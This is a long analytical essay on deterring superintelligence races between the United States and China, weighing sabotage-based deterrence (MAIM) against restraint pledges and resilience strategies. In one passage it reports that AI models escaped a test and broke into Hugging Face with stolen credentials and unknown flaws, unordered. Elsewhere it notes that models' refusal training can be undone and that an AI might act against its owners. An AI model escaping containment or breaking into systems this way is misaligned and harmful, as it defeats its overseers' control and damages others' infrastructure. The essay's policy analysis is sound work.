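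In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney explains that the prediction depends on three things happening in turn. China must expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. It must then attack American AI projects effectively enough to delay them by at least six months. Finally, the United States must back down instead of risking a world war. Delaney puts the chances at 70%, 60% and 60%, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened, or about 25% overall. Raising every step to 80% would still give only 51%.

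### What a deterrent needs

For a threat to deter a state from building superintelligence, four conditions have to hold:

- The state can recognise the line it must not cross.
- Its rival will learn in time that it has crossed the line.
- The rival can carry out the threat, and the state believes that it will.
- The state expects to be left in peace if it complies.

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a co-author of the draft treaty on AI limits, used a longer checklist in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). He also asked whether the threatened loss would outweigh what a state could gain from superintelligence. That gain might be permanent dominance, so almost any ordinary loss could seem small by comparison.

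Abecassis distinguishes deterrence by denial, which persuades a state that its project will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which persuades it that it will suffer even if the project succeeds. The lower steps of MAIM rely on denial, and the last on punishment. Denial is usually less likely to escalate a conflict, but it deters little unless failure is close to certain.

### A line that both sides can recognise

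Progress towards superintelligence may include no event as unmistakable as a nuclear attack. Wildeford and Delaney warn of "salami slicing", in which a country advances by steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Abecassis adds that developers often cannot predict what their next model will be able to do, and may discover new abilities after training. A company trying only to improve a model's programming might also make it better at AI research.

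Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does draw a line, at the recursion. They think sabotage would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival country were designing the next generation with no human help. They also argue that a threat doesn't have to be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid.

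That example does not settle the matter, because everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas a recursion could be much harder to tell from ordinary work. Suppose AI does its share of research instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. If AI does 80% of the work, research goes five times as fast. At 95% it goes 20 times as fast, and at 99% it goes 100 times as fast. Yet to outsiders, a laboratory at 95% might look much like one at 99%. Waiting for full automation would mean waiting until most of the speed-up had happened.

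Abecassis would therefore draw the line much earlier, for instance at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place. Inspectors could see whether a state had crossed such a line, but the line would also rule out many harmless and profitable uses of AI. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states might need earlier lines, and expect better inspections to make them possible.

### Intelligence in time

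Even a clear line is useless if nobody can tell when a rival crosses it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes this its central objection to MAIM. Satellite images reveal little about what a data centre's chips are doing, and spies might report only what the researchers believe, which may be wrong.

MAIM also depends on how fast AI improves. Abecassis cites people who think a recursion could finish before a rival had identified it and responded. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years. Delaney points out that MAIM works only if AI improves slowly enough that the rival isn't caught by surprise, but fast enough that someone could gain a decisive lead, since otherwise there is nothing worth attacking.

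The proposers hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to any particular project, but that would be blackmail, and states have good reason to resist it. Hendrycks and Khoja would begin with the espionage that intelligence agencies already conduct and add inspections as the two sides came to see their value. This is a reasonable way to start, but in the early years the threats would be based on the poorest information.

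A government with poor information may miss the danger, or it may attack a project that was years from success. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in the RAND critique *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, worried most about the second mistake. In a later essay, Mazarr quotes their warning that each side would study the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", which could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

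Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but attribute it to the race rather than to MAIM. They argue that states would fear a hidden breakthrough even if nobody had proposed a policy of sabotage. This reply is fair but incomplete. A government that has publicly promised to attack may find it harder to ignore a doubtful report, because doing so would show its rival that the promise was empty.

### Whether sabotage would work

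Defenders of MAIM have a strong case that AI projects are vulnerable. Leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of equipment in enormous buildings that give off a lot of heat. Hendrycks and Khoja also point to lax security at most AI companies and to a chip supply chain that a powerful state could block for months or years.

The war with Iran showed that data centres near a battlefield are easy targets. In March 2026 Amazon reported that drones had hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged another in Bahrain. But those buildings provided ordinary cloud services, were within easy reach of Iran, and came under attack during a war that had already begun, so the attacks are weak evidence of whether China would strike the American mainland to prevent a future danger.

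Such a strike would be far harder. According to Mazarr, neither country can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. China's known intercontinental missiles carry nuclear warheads, so American officers might mistake even a conventional strike for the start of a nuclear war. A state could also attack without missiles. Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in trucks in June 2025 and damaged bombers at distant bases, and Delaney suggests that China might secretly hire criminals to cut cables or blow up buildings. These methods suit a few attacks better than a campaign against hundreds of sites.

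The number of data centres an attacker must destroy depends on its goal. If a country with a million advanced chips lost 90% of them, the remaining 100,000 would still be enough to train a leading model. But a recursion needs chips to run thousands of AI researchers day and night, and the country could now run only a tenth as many. Destroying most of a rival's data centres might therefore slow a recursion greatly without ending it.

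Secret sabotage has limits too. Abecassis notes that engineers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to a saved copy if something goes wrong. The Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear centrifuges probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the table-top games on superintelligence that Abecassis describes, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects, but he had yet to see espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt AI development.

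But a delay may be enough. If China were still about six months behind the United States, as Wildeford and Delaney estimated in 2025, a single six-month disruption could let it catch up. Theft could have a similar effect without destroying anything, since a country that copied its rival's best model would fear that rival less. Delaney cautions that China has fewer chips and might not keep up even with the same model. A saboteur could also plant a hidden flaw in a model, or merely claim to have, which might make generals hesitate to use it in war.

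AI is also changing what hackers can do. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes how the OpenAI models that escaped a test in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models, by combining stolen credentials with previously unknown software flaws. Nobody had ordered them to attack this important part of the AI industry. A spy agency that gave similar models a target and time to prepare could presumably do more.

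An attacker who breaks in is still far from stopping a national AI programme. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that publicly known cyber operations have mostly served tactical purposes and fallen short of strategic expectations. He gives three reasons and expects AI to change all three, but to different degrees.

AI will help cyber defenders as well as attackers, and the country with the best AI will probably be the best at both. A lagging state's cyber threat would then weaken as the gap widened. That gives the lagging state a reason to attack early, before it is sure there is anything to fear. Accidental break-ins by test models would add to the danger, because Beijing might mistake them for the start of sabotage.

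### Whether a rival would believe the threat

A state that can sabotage a rival's AI project may still be afraid to do it. Wildeford and Delaney point out that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer some risk of American domination to risking a nuclear strike. Delaney adds that China has issued many "final warnings" over the years without acting on them, so Washington might wrongly conclude that China was bluffing again.

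A rough calculation with invented figures shows why the first steps are more credible than the later ones. Suppose that domination by the United States would be a loss of 100 for China, and that each kind of attack has some chance of preventing it and some expected harm to China, including harm from retaliation. China gains from attacking only if it is sure enough that the project would otherwise lead to domination.

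| Attack | Chance of stopping the project | Expected cost to China | How sure China must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret sabotage | 10% | 2 | 20% |
| Open cyberattack | 25% | 10 | 40% |
| Missile strikes | 60% | 45 | 75% |

China might try secret sabotage on little more than suspicion, but would need strong evidence to launch missiles. Its threat of sabotage is therefore more credible than its threat of a missile strike, but less likely to stop the project.

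The RAND critics also argue that the threat may not deter a country that believes it, because giving up the project loses it for certain, while carrying on loses it only if the sabotage works. Suppose success is worth 100 and the attempt costs 10. The country will go ahead unless sabotage has more than a 90% chance of stopping it. If the attacker also did 100 worth of damage elsewhere whenever it stopped the project, a 45% chance would be enough to deter the country. But damage on that scale would be an act of war, which is why Abecassis expects MAIM to shift from denial towards punishment.

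Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even against a country determined to build superintelligence. Threats tied to a recursion might steer the country towards safer methods. It would also have to spend money and time on protection, which would slow its research. If it fortified its data centres, refused to negotiate and ignored a series of small attacks, other states would know what it intended. By then, however, they could only accept the project or start something close to a war.

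They also argue that norms will change. Attacking a data centre seems outrageous today and training a model seems normal, but hardly anyone in 1930 would have taken mutual assured destruction seriously. They regard a state that seeks total dominance as the aggressor, and a threat to stop it as self-defence. That state is unlikely to agree, particularly if it sees its project as a source of medicines and economic growth, or as its own defence against a rival.

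Hendrycks and Khoja's reply leaves a problem with secrecy unsolved. They say that MAIM does not depend on anyone knowing who carried out an attack, since fear of failure can deter by itself. But they also want states to use small attacks to communicate growing alarm. The victim will miss that message if it blames a software fault or the wrong country. The attacker would have to admit what it had done to send a warning, and would then lose the protection of secrecy that made sabotage attractive.

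### Leaving a rival that complies in peace

A threat to sabotage a country that races for superintelligence implies a promise not to attack if it holds back. This promise receives less attention than the threat, but it matters just as much. Suppose a country expects a payoff of 60 if it holds back and its rival leaves it alone, 20 if it holds back and the rival attacks anyway, and 40 if it races. It should hold back only if it thinks the chance of being attacked after doing so is below one half.

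MAIM makes such a promise hard to believe. Intelligence agencies would need constant access to a rival's AI systems to know whether it was complying, and they would have to prepare attacks in advance. A country that found their malware would suspect it was there for an attack, as it would if it found malware in its nuclear command systems. The games that Abecassis describes and Root's simplest model both produced mutual sabotage.

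Inspections could make the promise more credible by distinguishing ordinary data centres from dangerous projects. Each country could then say exactly what it would not sabotage. Delaney also thinks that if China were frightened enough to attack, it would probably accept limits on its own AI in return for American ones, because sabotaging American projects while racing ahead itself would only invite retaliation. Such an agreement would turn MAIM into a way of enforcing agreed limits, as Hendrycks and Khoja hope.

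### The disputed comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the standoff between two countries that can each retaliate after a nuclear attack. Mazarr argues that MAD helped keep the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on constant readiness to strike first.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
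| What brings a response | A nuclear attack | Progress that looks threatening |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What a state risks by waiting | Little, if its forces can survive | Perhaps its only chance to respond |
| What a false alarm could cause | Nuclear war | Sabotage, and possibly retaliation for it |

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made MAD work, including a clear line, visible attacks, a known attacker and retaliation that was almost sure to succeed. They find that AI sabotage has none of these in the same way. Their list also includes control, since a nuclear missile does not launch itself but an advanced AI might act against its owner's wishes.

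Hendrycks and Khoja consider this the wrong test. They say the comparison with MAD was meant to explain the idea, and that the argument for MAIM rests on the features of AI. MAD has survived even though its assumptions have often fit reality imperfectly. They acknowledge that MAIM is a form of pre-emption, and compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

This answers the complaint about the analogy, but it also removes much of the reassurance the analogy offered. Decades without nuclear war are some evidence that secure retaliation discourages attack, but not that rivals can live peacefully while each is ready to cripple the other's most valuable industry. Iran is also a worrying model, because the 2025 strikes on its nuclear sites did not prevent a larger war.

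The most serious difference is in the row on waiting. Secure nuclear forces let a leader wait out an alarm. Under MAIM, a rival that finished its project first might be able to block any attack, so a nervous government could feel it had to act at once. But a mistake under MAIM need not be fatal. Wrongly sabotaging a training run wastes money and time, and both governments could still step back.

### How people respond in exercises

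RAND has put American decision-makers through a simulated crisis to study how they might react to a rival's AI lead. Girven reports that the team ran 52 exercises in a year, using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time. At two hours each, that is about 13 players per exercise.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) draws on six runs of Two Moonshots, the scenario closest to MAIM. Players acted as senior officials advising the president. They first learned from intelligence reports that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had passed a performance threshold it called AGI, and asked for government support.

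Many players wanted to speed up American AI by investing in it, relaxing energy rules or giving companies access to sensitive government data. Their other choices depended largely on their beliefs about the technology. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would keep a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive responses that would have cut short the government's usual procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about dangers to humanity tended to favour countering China's progress or accelerating America's, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

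The players also argued over whether the claimed 12-month Chinese timetable was realistic and whether the American company had really built AGI. Under MAIM, real officials would have to answer such questions before ordering an attack. Predd and colleagues report that players wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI brought a durable advantage, which suggests they did not think it could yet.

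Six runs of a two-hour game are weak evidence about what a president would do. The players' choices put no real cities at risk, and the exercise tested American reactions to China, while the debate over MAIM is mostly about how China would react to the United States. But the results fit the critics' concern that people would respond to their own beliefs about AI more than to any agreed line.

### What China appears to believe

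China has made no known public threat to sabotage American AI projects, and most of what outsiders know about its views on superintelligence comes from American analysts. Mazarr wrote in February 2026 that, according to most reports, Chinese experts did not see a moment of severe strategic disadvantage approaching. They saw the competition as gradual, and thought that using AI throughout the economy mattered as much as having the most capable model. They also saw long-term advantages in open models, which can spread Chinese technology abroad even if they are less powerful.

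Delaney adds that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence. If the sceptics are wrong, China might be working on other designs when an American project succeeded, and never issue the threat that MAIM depends on. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts understand the stakes as well as American ones do. But those analysts could understand the argument about the stakes without accepting it, and a government would need to be very sure the argument was right before attacking a nuclear power.

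In July 2026 Xi gave a speech that, according to CSIS, presented China as the leader of a new global order in AI. That ambition does not by itself show that Beijing fears an imminent American breakthrough. A government with that aim might respond to an American lead by trying to catch up, but it might also be more sensitive to losing ground. China's disarmament ambassador objected in 2021 to using AI to seek absolute military superiority, so Beijing is familiar with the idea of a dangerous lead, even if it is less familiar with the idea of superintelligence.

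These views could change quickly. The 2026 break-ins, or an American announcement that AI had taken over its own development, might persuade Chinese leaders that the decisive moment was near. CNAS (2026) divides the rivalry into four phases: both countries pursue AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it, and both have it. The danger that MAIM addresses would be greatest in the second phase, but CNAS warns that the phases may be hard to distinguish if nobody can tell when AGI arrives. China could move from little concern to alarm before there is time to agree on rules for sabotage.

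Delaney lists raising China's concern about a race to superintelligence among the policies that would strengthen deterrence under MAIM. But this could also increase the risk of war, because a state has the strongest motive for preventive war when it becomes convinced it is about to lose everything. Warning China that AI might escape human control would be safer than warning it that America might soon dominate the world, because China could respond to the first warning by cooperating.

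### Whether to leave data centres exposed

The practical dispute is over how far countries should protect their AI projects. MAIM works only if the projects remain open to attack. Delaney writes that this could mean, for example, choosing not to seek the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see more and would have less need for missiles. The resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend would require making the projects harder to attack.

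Leaving computers open to a rival's spies would also leave them open to criminals and terrorists. No American company would want to weaken the protection of its most valuable product, and Congress would be unhappy with a president who asked for that. Wildeford and Delaney expect that negotiating under a Chinese threat would look like giving in to blackmail. They describe a tougher alternative, in which the United States would fortify its data centres, conceal its progress and promise massive retaliation for any attack. The United States could then still hope to win, but China would know less about what it had to fear.

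Fortification is also most dangerous when it comes late. If one country began burying its data centres just as its AI pulled ahead, its rival might decide to attack before the work was finished. Each country would have less reason to see the other's fortification as preparation for a bid for superintelligence if both improved their security now, while neither has a decisive lead.

Some of MAIM's steadying measures would be useful even to governments that rejected its threats of sabotage. New data centres could go up away from cities and military bases, so that an attack on one would be less likely to kill many people or look like the start of a general war. Washington and Beijing could tell each other privately which kinds of interference they would treat as acts of war. Delaney also recommends research on how to verify limits on AI, whether a government wants to slow the race or win it.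 A president who could confirm that a rival's data centre was doing harmless work would have no reason to sabotage it.

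## Promising not to exploit an AI lead

A country that is ahead in AI could try to remove its rival's reason for sabotage or war. It could promise never to use its lead to threaten the rival's survival, and take steps that would make breaking the promise harmful to itself or even impossible. Researchers call this strategy restraint. The promise matters most when the leading country has a decisive advantage, but it is also least convincing then, because that country could break almost any promise and withstand the consequences. A rival that doubts such an advantage is coming needs less persuading, so restraint is most likely to work while that doubt lasts.

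### How likely a preventive attack is

The value of such a promise depends on how likely an attack would be without it. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) set out the variables that create pressure for preventive war and applied them to AGI in three scenarios. They judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms.

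Leaders' beliefs about AI matter most. Another version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, found that an attack is more likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and most likely if they also expect change to be rapid and the first country's advantage to last.

Growth and military advantage determine how much a state would lose by letting its rival go ahead. Speed matters because a gradual shift leaves time to adjust the terms of peace. Durability matters because a state that expects to catch up in two years may accept being weaker until then. An attack makes sense to a government only if it holds most of these beliefs at once and also thinks that the attack would work and that it could survive the retaliation. This helps explain why the overall probability is low.

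Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (2025), that the finding poses a dilemma. Governments that learn how powerful AI may become could be more tempted to attack, but keeping that knowledge from them is hard to defend. A credible promise of restraint would ease the dilemma, because a government could then take AI seriously without assuming that a rival would use it to crush its country.

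Burdette and Demelash also found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, so the leader may be more dangerous than the country that is behind. One reason could be that the leader would already know what AGI can do, while a follower would have to act on a forecast. Jacob Stokes, a former White House official now at CNAS, has said that US agencies should begin assessing what intelligence would justify extreme measures, including strikes on Chinese data centres, to stop China from reaching AGI. History is more reassuring, since the United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its monopoly.

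In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and technology companies racing to build advanced AI. The game's developers reported that players who act as governments and think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Players lose nothing by starting a war in a game, so the result shows that people can find the argument for attacking persuasive, but it is weak evidence of how often real leaders would act on it.

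### Five ways to make a promise believable

A country gives up nothing by offering a private assurance, so an aggressive country would offer one as readily as a peaceful one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines five ways the United States could be more convincing. Four are costly signals, in which a country takes on a burden that either reveals its intentions or changes what it would gain by breaking its word. The fifth, a foreclosure guarantee, would make the country unable to break its promise.

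| Option | When the cost falls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if the country breaks its promise | A law that makes the president consult Congress before a first strike |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever the country does later | Paying now for research on making AI models obey their rules |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever the country does | Committing to pay for that research every year |
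| Reducible cost | At once, but the country recovers it by keeping its promise | Keeping AI chips abroad, where a third party could seize them |
| Foreclosure guarantee | No penalty, because the country can no longer break its promise | AI models that always refuse to help dominate another country |

A first strike here means any attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation, with or without nuclear weapons.

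One of the more practical measures is for developers to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model's specification, the document that sets out how the model should behave. The United States has already promised such respect in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China. The rule would be only a signal if developers could easily delete it, but it would become a guarantee if nobody could remove it or trick the model into ignoring it.

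Patell and Guest suggest some ways to strengthen the signal without going that far. The government could require a public process for changing the rule, audit any version of the model that lacked the rule, and let as few people as possible use such versions. An official who wanted the model's help with an attack would then face delays and leave a record.

### A promise in numbers

Patell and Guest use a simple game to work out which signals could prevent a war. State A is about to gain a decisive lead in AI, and state B must decide whether to attack first. In the game, a war now would leave each side 20 worse off than peace. If A gets its lead and uses it to dominate B, B loses 100. A would gain 80 from this if it is aggressive and nothing if it is restrained, but B does not know which kind of state A is.

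B should attack if it thinks the chance of domination is above 20%, because a 20% chance of losing 100 is as bad as a certain loss of 20. A can try to reassure B before B decides. The table shows what an aggressive A could expect after gaining its lead.

| What A did beforehand | If A dominates B | If A holds back | What A does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 0 | Dominates |
| Made a promise that would cost 50 to break | 30 | 0 | Dominates |
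| Made a promise that would cost 100 to break | −20 | 0 | Holds back |
| Spent 20 that it cannot recover | 60 | −20 | Dominates |
| Deposited 100 that it gets back only by holding back | −20 | 0 | Holds back |

A promise works if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from domination, which is 80 here. With a penalty of 100, even an aggressive A would hold back, so B would be safe without knowing A's intentions.

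Spending 20 at the start does not help, because the money is gone whatever A does next. Spending more would not help either, because an aggressive A would pay more than a restrained one. A restrained A would pay at most 20 to avoid a war that would cost it 20. An aggressive A would pay up to 100, because it would avoid the war and also gain 80 from domination. Any price high enough to deter an aggressive country would therefore also deter a restrained one. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

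A promise would reveal A's intentions in one case. Suppose an aggressive A fears that B will catch up and challenge it, so leaving its lead unused would lower its payoff by 30. If breaking the promise would lower its payoff by 120, A would end up with −40 by breaking it and −30 by keeping it. Both are worse than the −20 it would get from a war now, so an aggressive A would refuse to make the promise. A restrained A would still make it, so B could believe it.

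### Growing power and changing intentions

The hardest part is finding a penalty large enough to deter a country from breaking its promise. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gains from it. Other governments could do little to punish a country with a decisive lead.

Material penalties could also matter less as AI makes a country richer. A deposit of $100 billion might look trivial to a country whose economy had grown many times larger. The deposit could grow with the economy, or consist of things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as historical artefacts. An advantage of using chips as the deposit is that the United States could leave them abroad indefinitely and keep using them remotely. It might try to take them back by force, but the country holding them could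 destroy them at the first sign of an attack on the rival. The United States would therefore have to strike both countries at once.

A country's intentions can also change, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. In the game, a penalty of 100 would restrain leaders who valued domination at 80, but not successors who valued it at 150. If B put the chance of such successors above 20%, it would attack even if it fully trusted A's present leaders. Rivals have reason to worry about this, since the United States agreed to the Iran nuclear deal in 2015 and left it in 2018 under a new president. A decisive lead might also change the aims of people already in office, and nobody could judge that from their past conduct because no official has held so much power.

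A pledge is more likely to prevent an attack if the rival is unsure whether superintelligence will be decisive or who will get it first. Suppose China sees a 50% chance that superintelligence can bring a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States will get it first, and a 90% chance that Washington would then use it to dominate China. The combined chance of domination is 22.5%, just above the 20% that justifies an attack in the game. A pledge that lowered the 90% to 60% would bring the combined chance down to 15%. If China were certain that superintelligence would be decisive and that the United States would get it first, the same pledge would leave the chance of domination at 60%, three times the threshold.

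A promise also has to last only as long as the danger. If a rival expects to catch up or gain some other advantage within three years, it needs to trust the promise only for that long. Secure nuclear forces would help too, because they make war more destructive and domination less likely.

### Removing the ability to attack

A foreclosure guarantee would avoid the problem of setting a penalty, but nobody can yet provide one. Users regularly get AI models to do things that their developers tried to prevent, and anyone who controls a model's underlying files can cheaply undo much of its training to refuse. China would also need proof that the models it knew about were safe and that the United States had no others. Proving that there were no others would require inspections across the United States.

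Even perfect inspections would leave two further difficulties. An AI that refused to design weapons could still make discoveries in physics or chemistry that people turned into weapons. It could also help to build a successor that did not refuse. Patell and Guest consider a model that would help to build a successor only if it had the same guarantee. But this would fix an AI's behaviour, including any mistakes in it, across many generations, and people may need to change an AI's goals to keep it safe.

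The guarantee could apply to weapons instead. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", weapons that work only against an attacker. Such a weapon would have to detect reliably that an attack was under way, and each side would have reason to fake or hide the evidence. A limit on where weapons work would be simpler, since a missile could disable itself on entering China's airspace. But that missile could not retaliate against China, so the United States could not put this limit on its nuclear deterrent. The limit would better suit new weapons for defending ships or bases, and it would reassure China only if these weapons made up a large part of the American arsenal.

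Another idea is to damage the attacker automatically. If sensors detected an American first strike, for example, a switch could cut the power to important military data centres. Patell and Guest point to a partial precedent in the Iran nuclear deal, under which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. European governments used this mechanism in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result. A physical switch would work without anyone's recognition, but this also means that a false alarm could cripple American forces during a crisis. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept anything so drastic today.

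### Steps that Washington could take sooner

Changes to American law would be weaker but more realistic. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president who uses force without Congress's approval must report to Congress within 48 hours and normally stop within 60 days. Presidents have argued that limited operations do not count, as in Libya in 2011 and Syria in 2018. The Trump administration said its 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear sites needed no approval.

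Congress could require consultation before any first strike, but it would have to define "first strike" carefully. A 2014 bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an AI-aided attack could involve no soldiers and finish in an hour. Congress could also close the exceptions that let a president keep covert operations from most of its members, and ban the most restrictive kind of secrecy for weapons developed with AI.

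These measures would make a secret, sudden attack harder to arrange. They would reassure China less if it thought Congress was as hostile as the president. They could even alarm China, which might take a new rule for AI-designed weapons as a sign that such weapons were nearly ready. Patell and Guest expect the benefits to outweigh this risk, since the rule would be weak evidence of a decisive advantage.

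Diplomacy could help repair trust when governments change, because each administration could renew the promise. A report that RAND summarised in October 2025 suggests that the United States reject absolute versions of victory over China, accept the legitimacy of the Chinese Communist Party, and join China in accepting mutual nuclear deterrence. Such statements are easy to make, but they address China's fear more directly than a general promise of peaceful intentions. If a later president withdrew them, Beijing would also have some warning that American aims had changed.

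### Two strategies that add resilience

Restraint does nothing to protect a country if its rival attacks anyway. Mazarr proposes a strategy called "Resilient Equilibrium" that joins promises to stronger defences. It has four parts:

- The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and avoid using new AI abilities in ways that suggest they want to subjugate others.
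- American intelligence agencies watch rival projects closely, and look out for misuse and loss of control.
- The United States keeps investing in AI so that it does not fall decisively behind.
- It makes its AI industry harder to destroy by hiding, dispersing and defending facilities, and prepares the rest of society for cyberattacks and other disruption.

Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so he thinks no country will suddenly be able to dominate the rest. He worries more about separate dangers, such as engineered diseases and AI systems that escape control. In February 2026 he wrote that the first of these threats might appear within months, and the break-ins by American AI models that summer confirmed his warning. But the break-ins do not show that progress will stay gradual, the assumption his strategy depends on most.

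Frelinger and Mueller emphasise protection even more. Under their AGI Rideout strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, so that it could avoid disaster however the technology developed. The strategy draws on measures that stabilised the Cold War, and aims neither to win the AI race nor to slow it.

| | Restraint | Resilient Equilibrium | AGI Rideout |
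|---|---|---|---|
| Main protection against war | Promises that are costly or impossible to break | Pledges not to attack AI programmes, and resilience | Resilience, and ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces |
| Approach to the race | Accepts that the United States may gain a decisive lead | Keep up, to avoid falling decisively behind | Avoid disaster, without trying to win the race or slow it |
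| Main weakness | The rival has to believe the promise | A sudden leap could make the pledges worthless | A rival may mistake protection for preparation to dominate |

All three strategies would let the United States keep developing AI. Unlike MAIM, none of them depends on threatening to sabotage a rival's project. Restraint is meant to ease the fears of the country that is behind. Resilience does more to ease the fears of the country that is ahead, which has less reason to strike early if it can survive an attack.

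The state leading in AI could bomb a rival's data centres to preserve its monopoly without threatening the rival's survival. Mazarr's pledge not to attack AI programmes would rule this out, but restraint as Patell and Guest define it may not. Burdette and Demelash consider this kind of attack the more likely one, so a useful American promise would include both restraint and Mazarr's pledge.

The strategies can also conflict. Chips held abroad make a promise credible because someone else can seize them, whereas resilience requires chips that an enemy cannot reach. The United States could deposit some of its chips and protect the rest, but the more it protected, the less the deposit would restrain it.

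### The cost to the United States

Some American analysts would object that restraint gives China too much. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) argues that agreements are unlikely to moderate the rivalry and would probably disadvantage the United States. It says China has accepted the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to avoid enforcement.

Chinese cheating matters less here than in a treaty, because the United States could adopt restraint without depending on China to comply. Patell and Guest add that the restraint is meant to benefit the United States by preventing a war that would be extremely damaging even if it won. During the Cold War, American planners sometimes shaped their nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war. The United States would give up only the option to threaten another country's survival, and could still compete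 in trade, technology and ordinary military strength.

The objection is stronger if China can widen the promise. Patell and Guest acknowledge that once the United States can bind itself, rivals may press it to accept other demands. The obvious demand would concern Taiwan, which Beijing considers part of China. Beijing could call American help in defending the island a violation of Chinese sovereignty. An AI model with a vague rule about sovereignty might then refuse to help in the war that American forces most expect to fight. The wording would have to make clear that the promise protects China's survival as a state and does not settle who governs Taiwan.

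### Why China might not believe it

Hendrycks and Khoja think states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence, whatever it promises. Recent history partly supports this view. Libya gave up its programmes for weapons of mass destruction in 2003 in return for better relations with the West, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its government. The United States went to war with Iran five days after *Demonstrating Restraint* appeared, which did not help it build the reputation that Patell and Guest say would make its promises more credible.

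They answer that Hendrycks and Khoja overlook the possibility of building trust deliberately, and that China does not have to trust Washington completely, only to think that waiting is less dangerous than attacking a nuclear power. That should not be difficult at present, since according to Mazarr, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual. A promise made now would have time to become familiar law and practice. If Washington waited until its lead was obvious, Beijing would have good reason to see the promise as a trick to gain time.

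### Promises about privately owned AI

Patell and Guest argue that a promise by the US government would matter even though companies are building the most powerful American AI, because the armed forces can buy what they need. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The government may also become more involved in AI development as the technology becomes more important to national security.

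China might see little difference between the companies and the state. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American power. A promise from a company alone would therefore do little to reassure Beijing.

A promise from the government alone would not be enough, because the companies write the rules their models follow and can change them. Congress could require every leading developer to include a rule about respecting other states' sovereignty and to report any change to it. The requirement would be hardest to apply to models sold to the Pentagon, which buys AI partly to plan attacks and would want versions with fewer limits. Chinese analysts would pay most attention to those versions, which Washington would be least willing to discuss.
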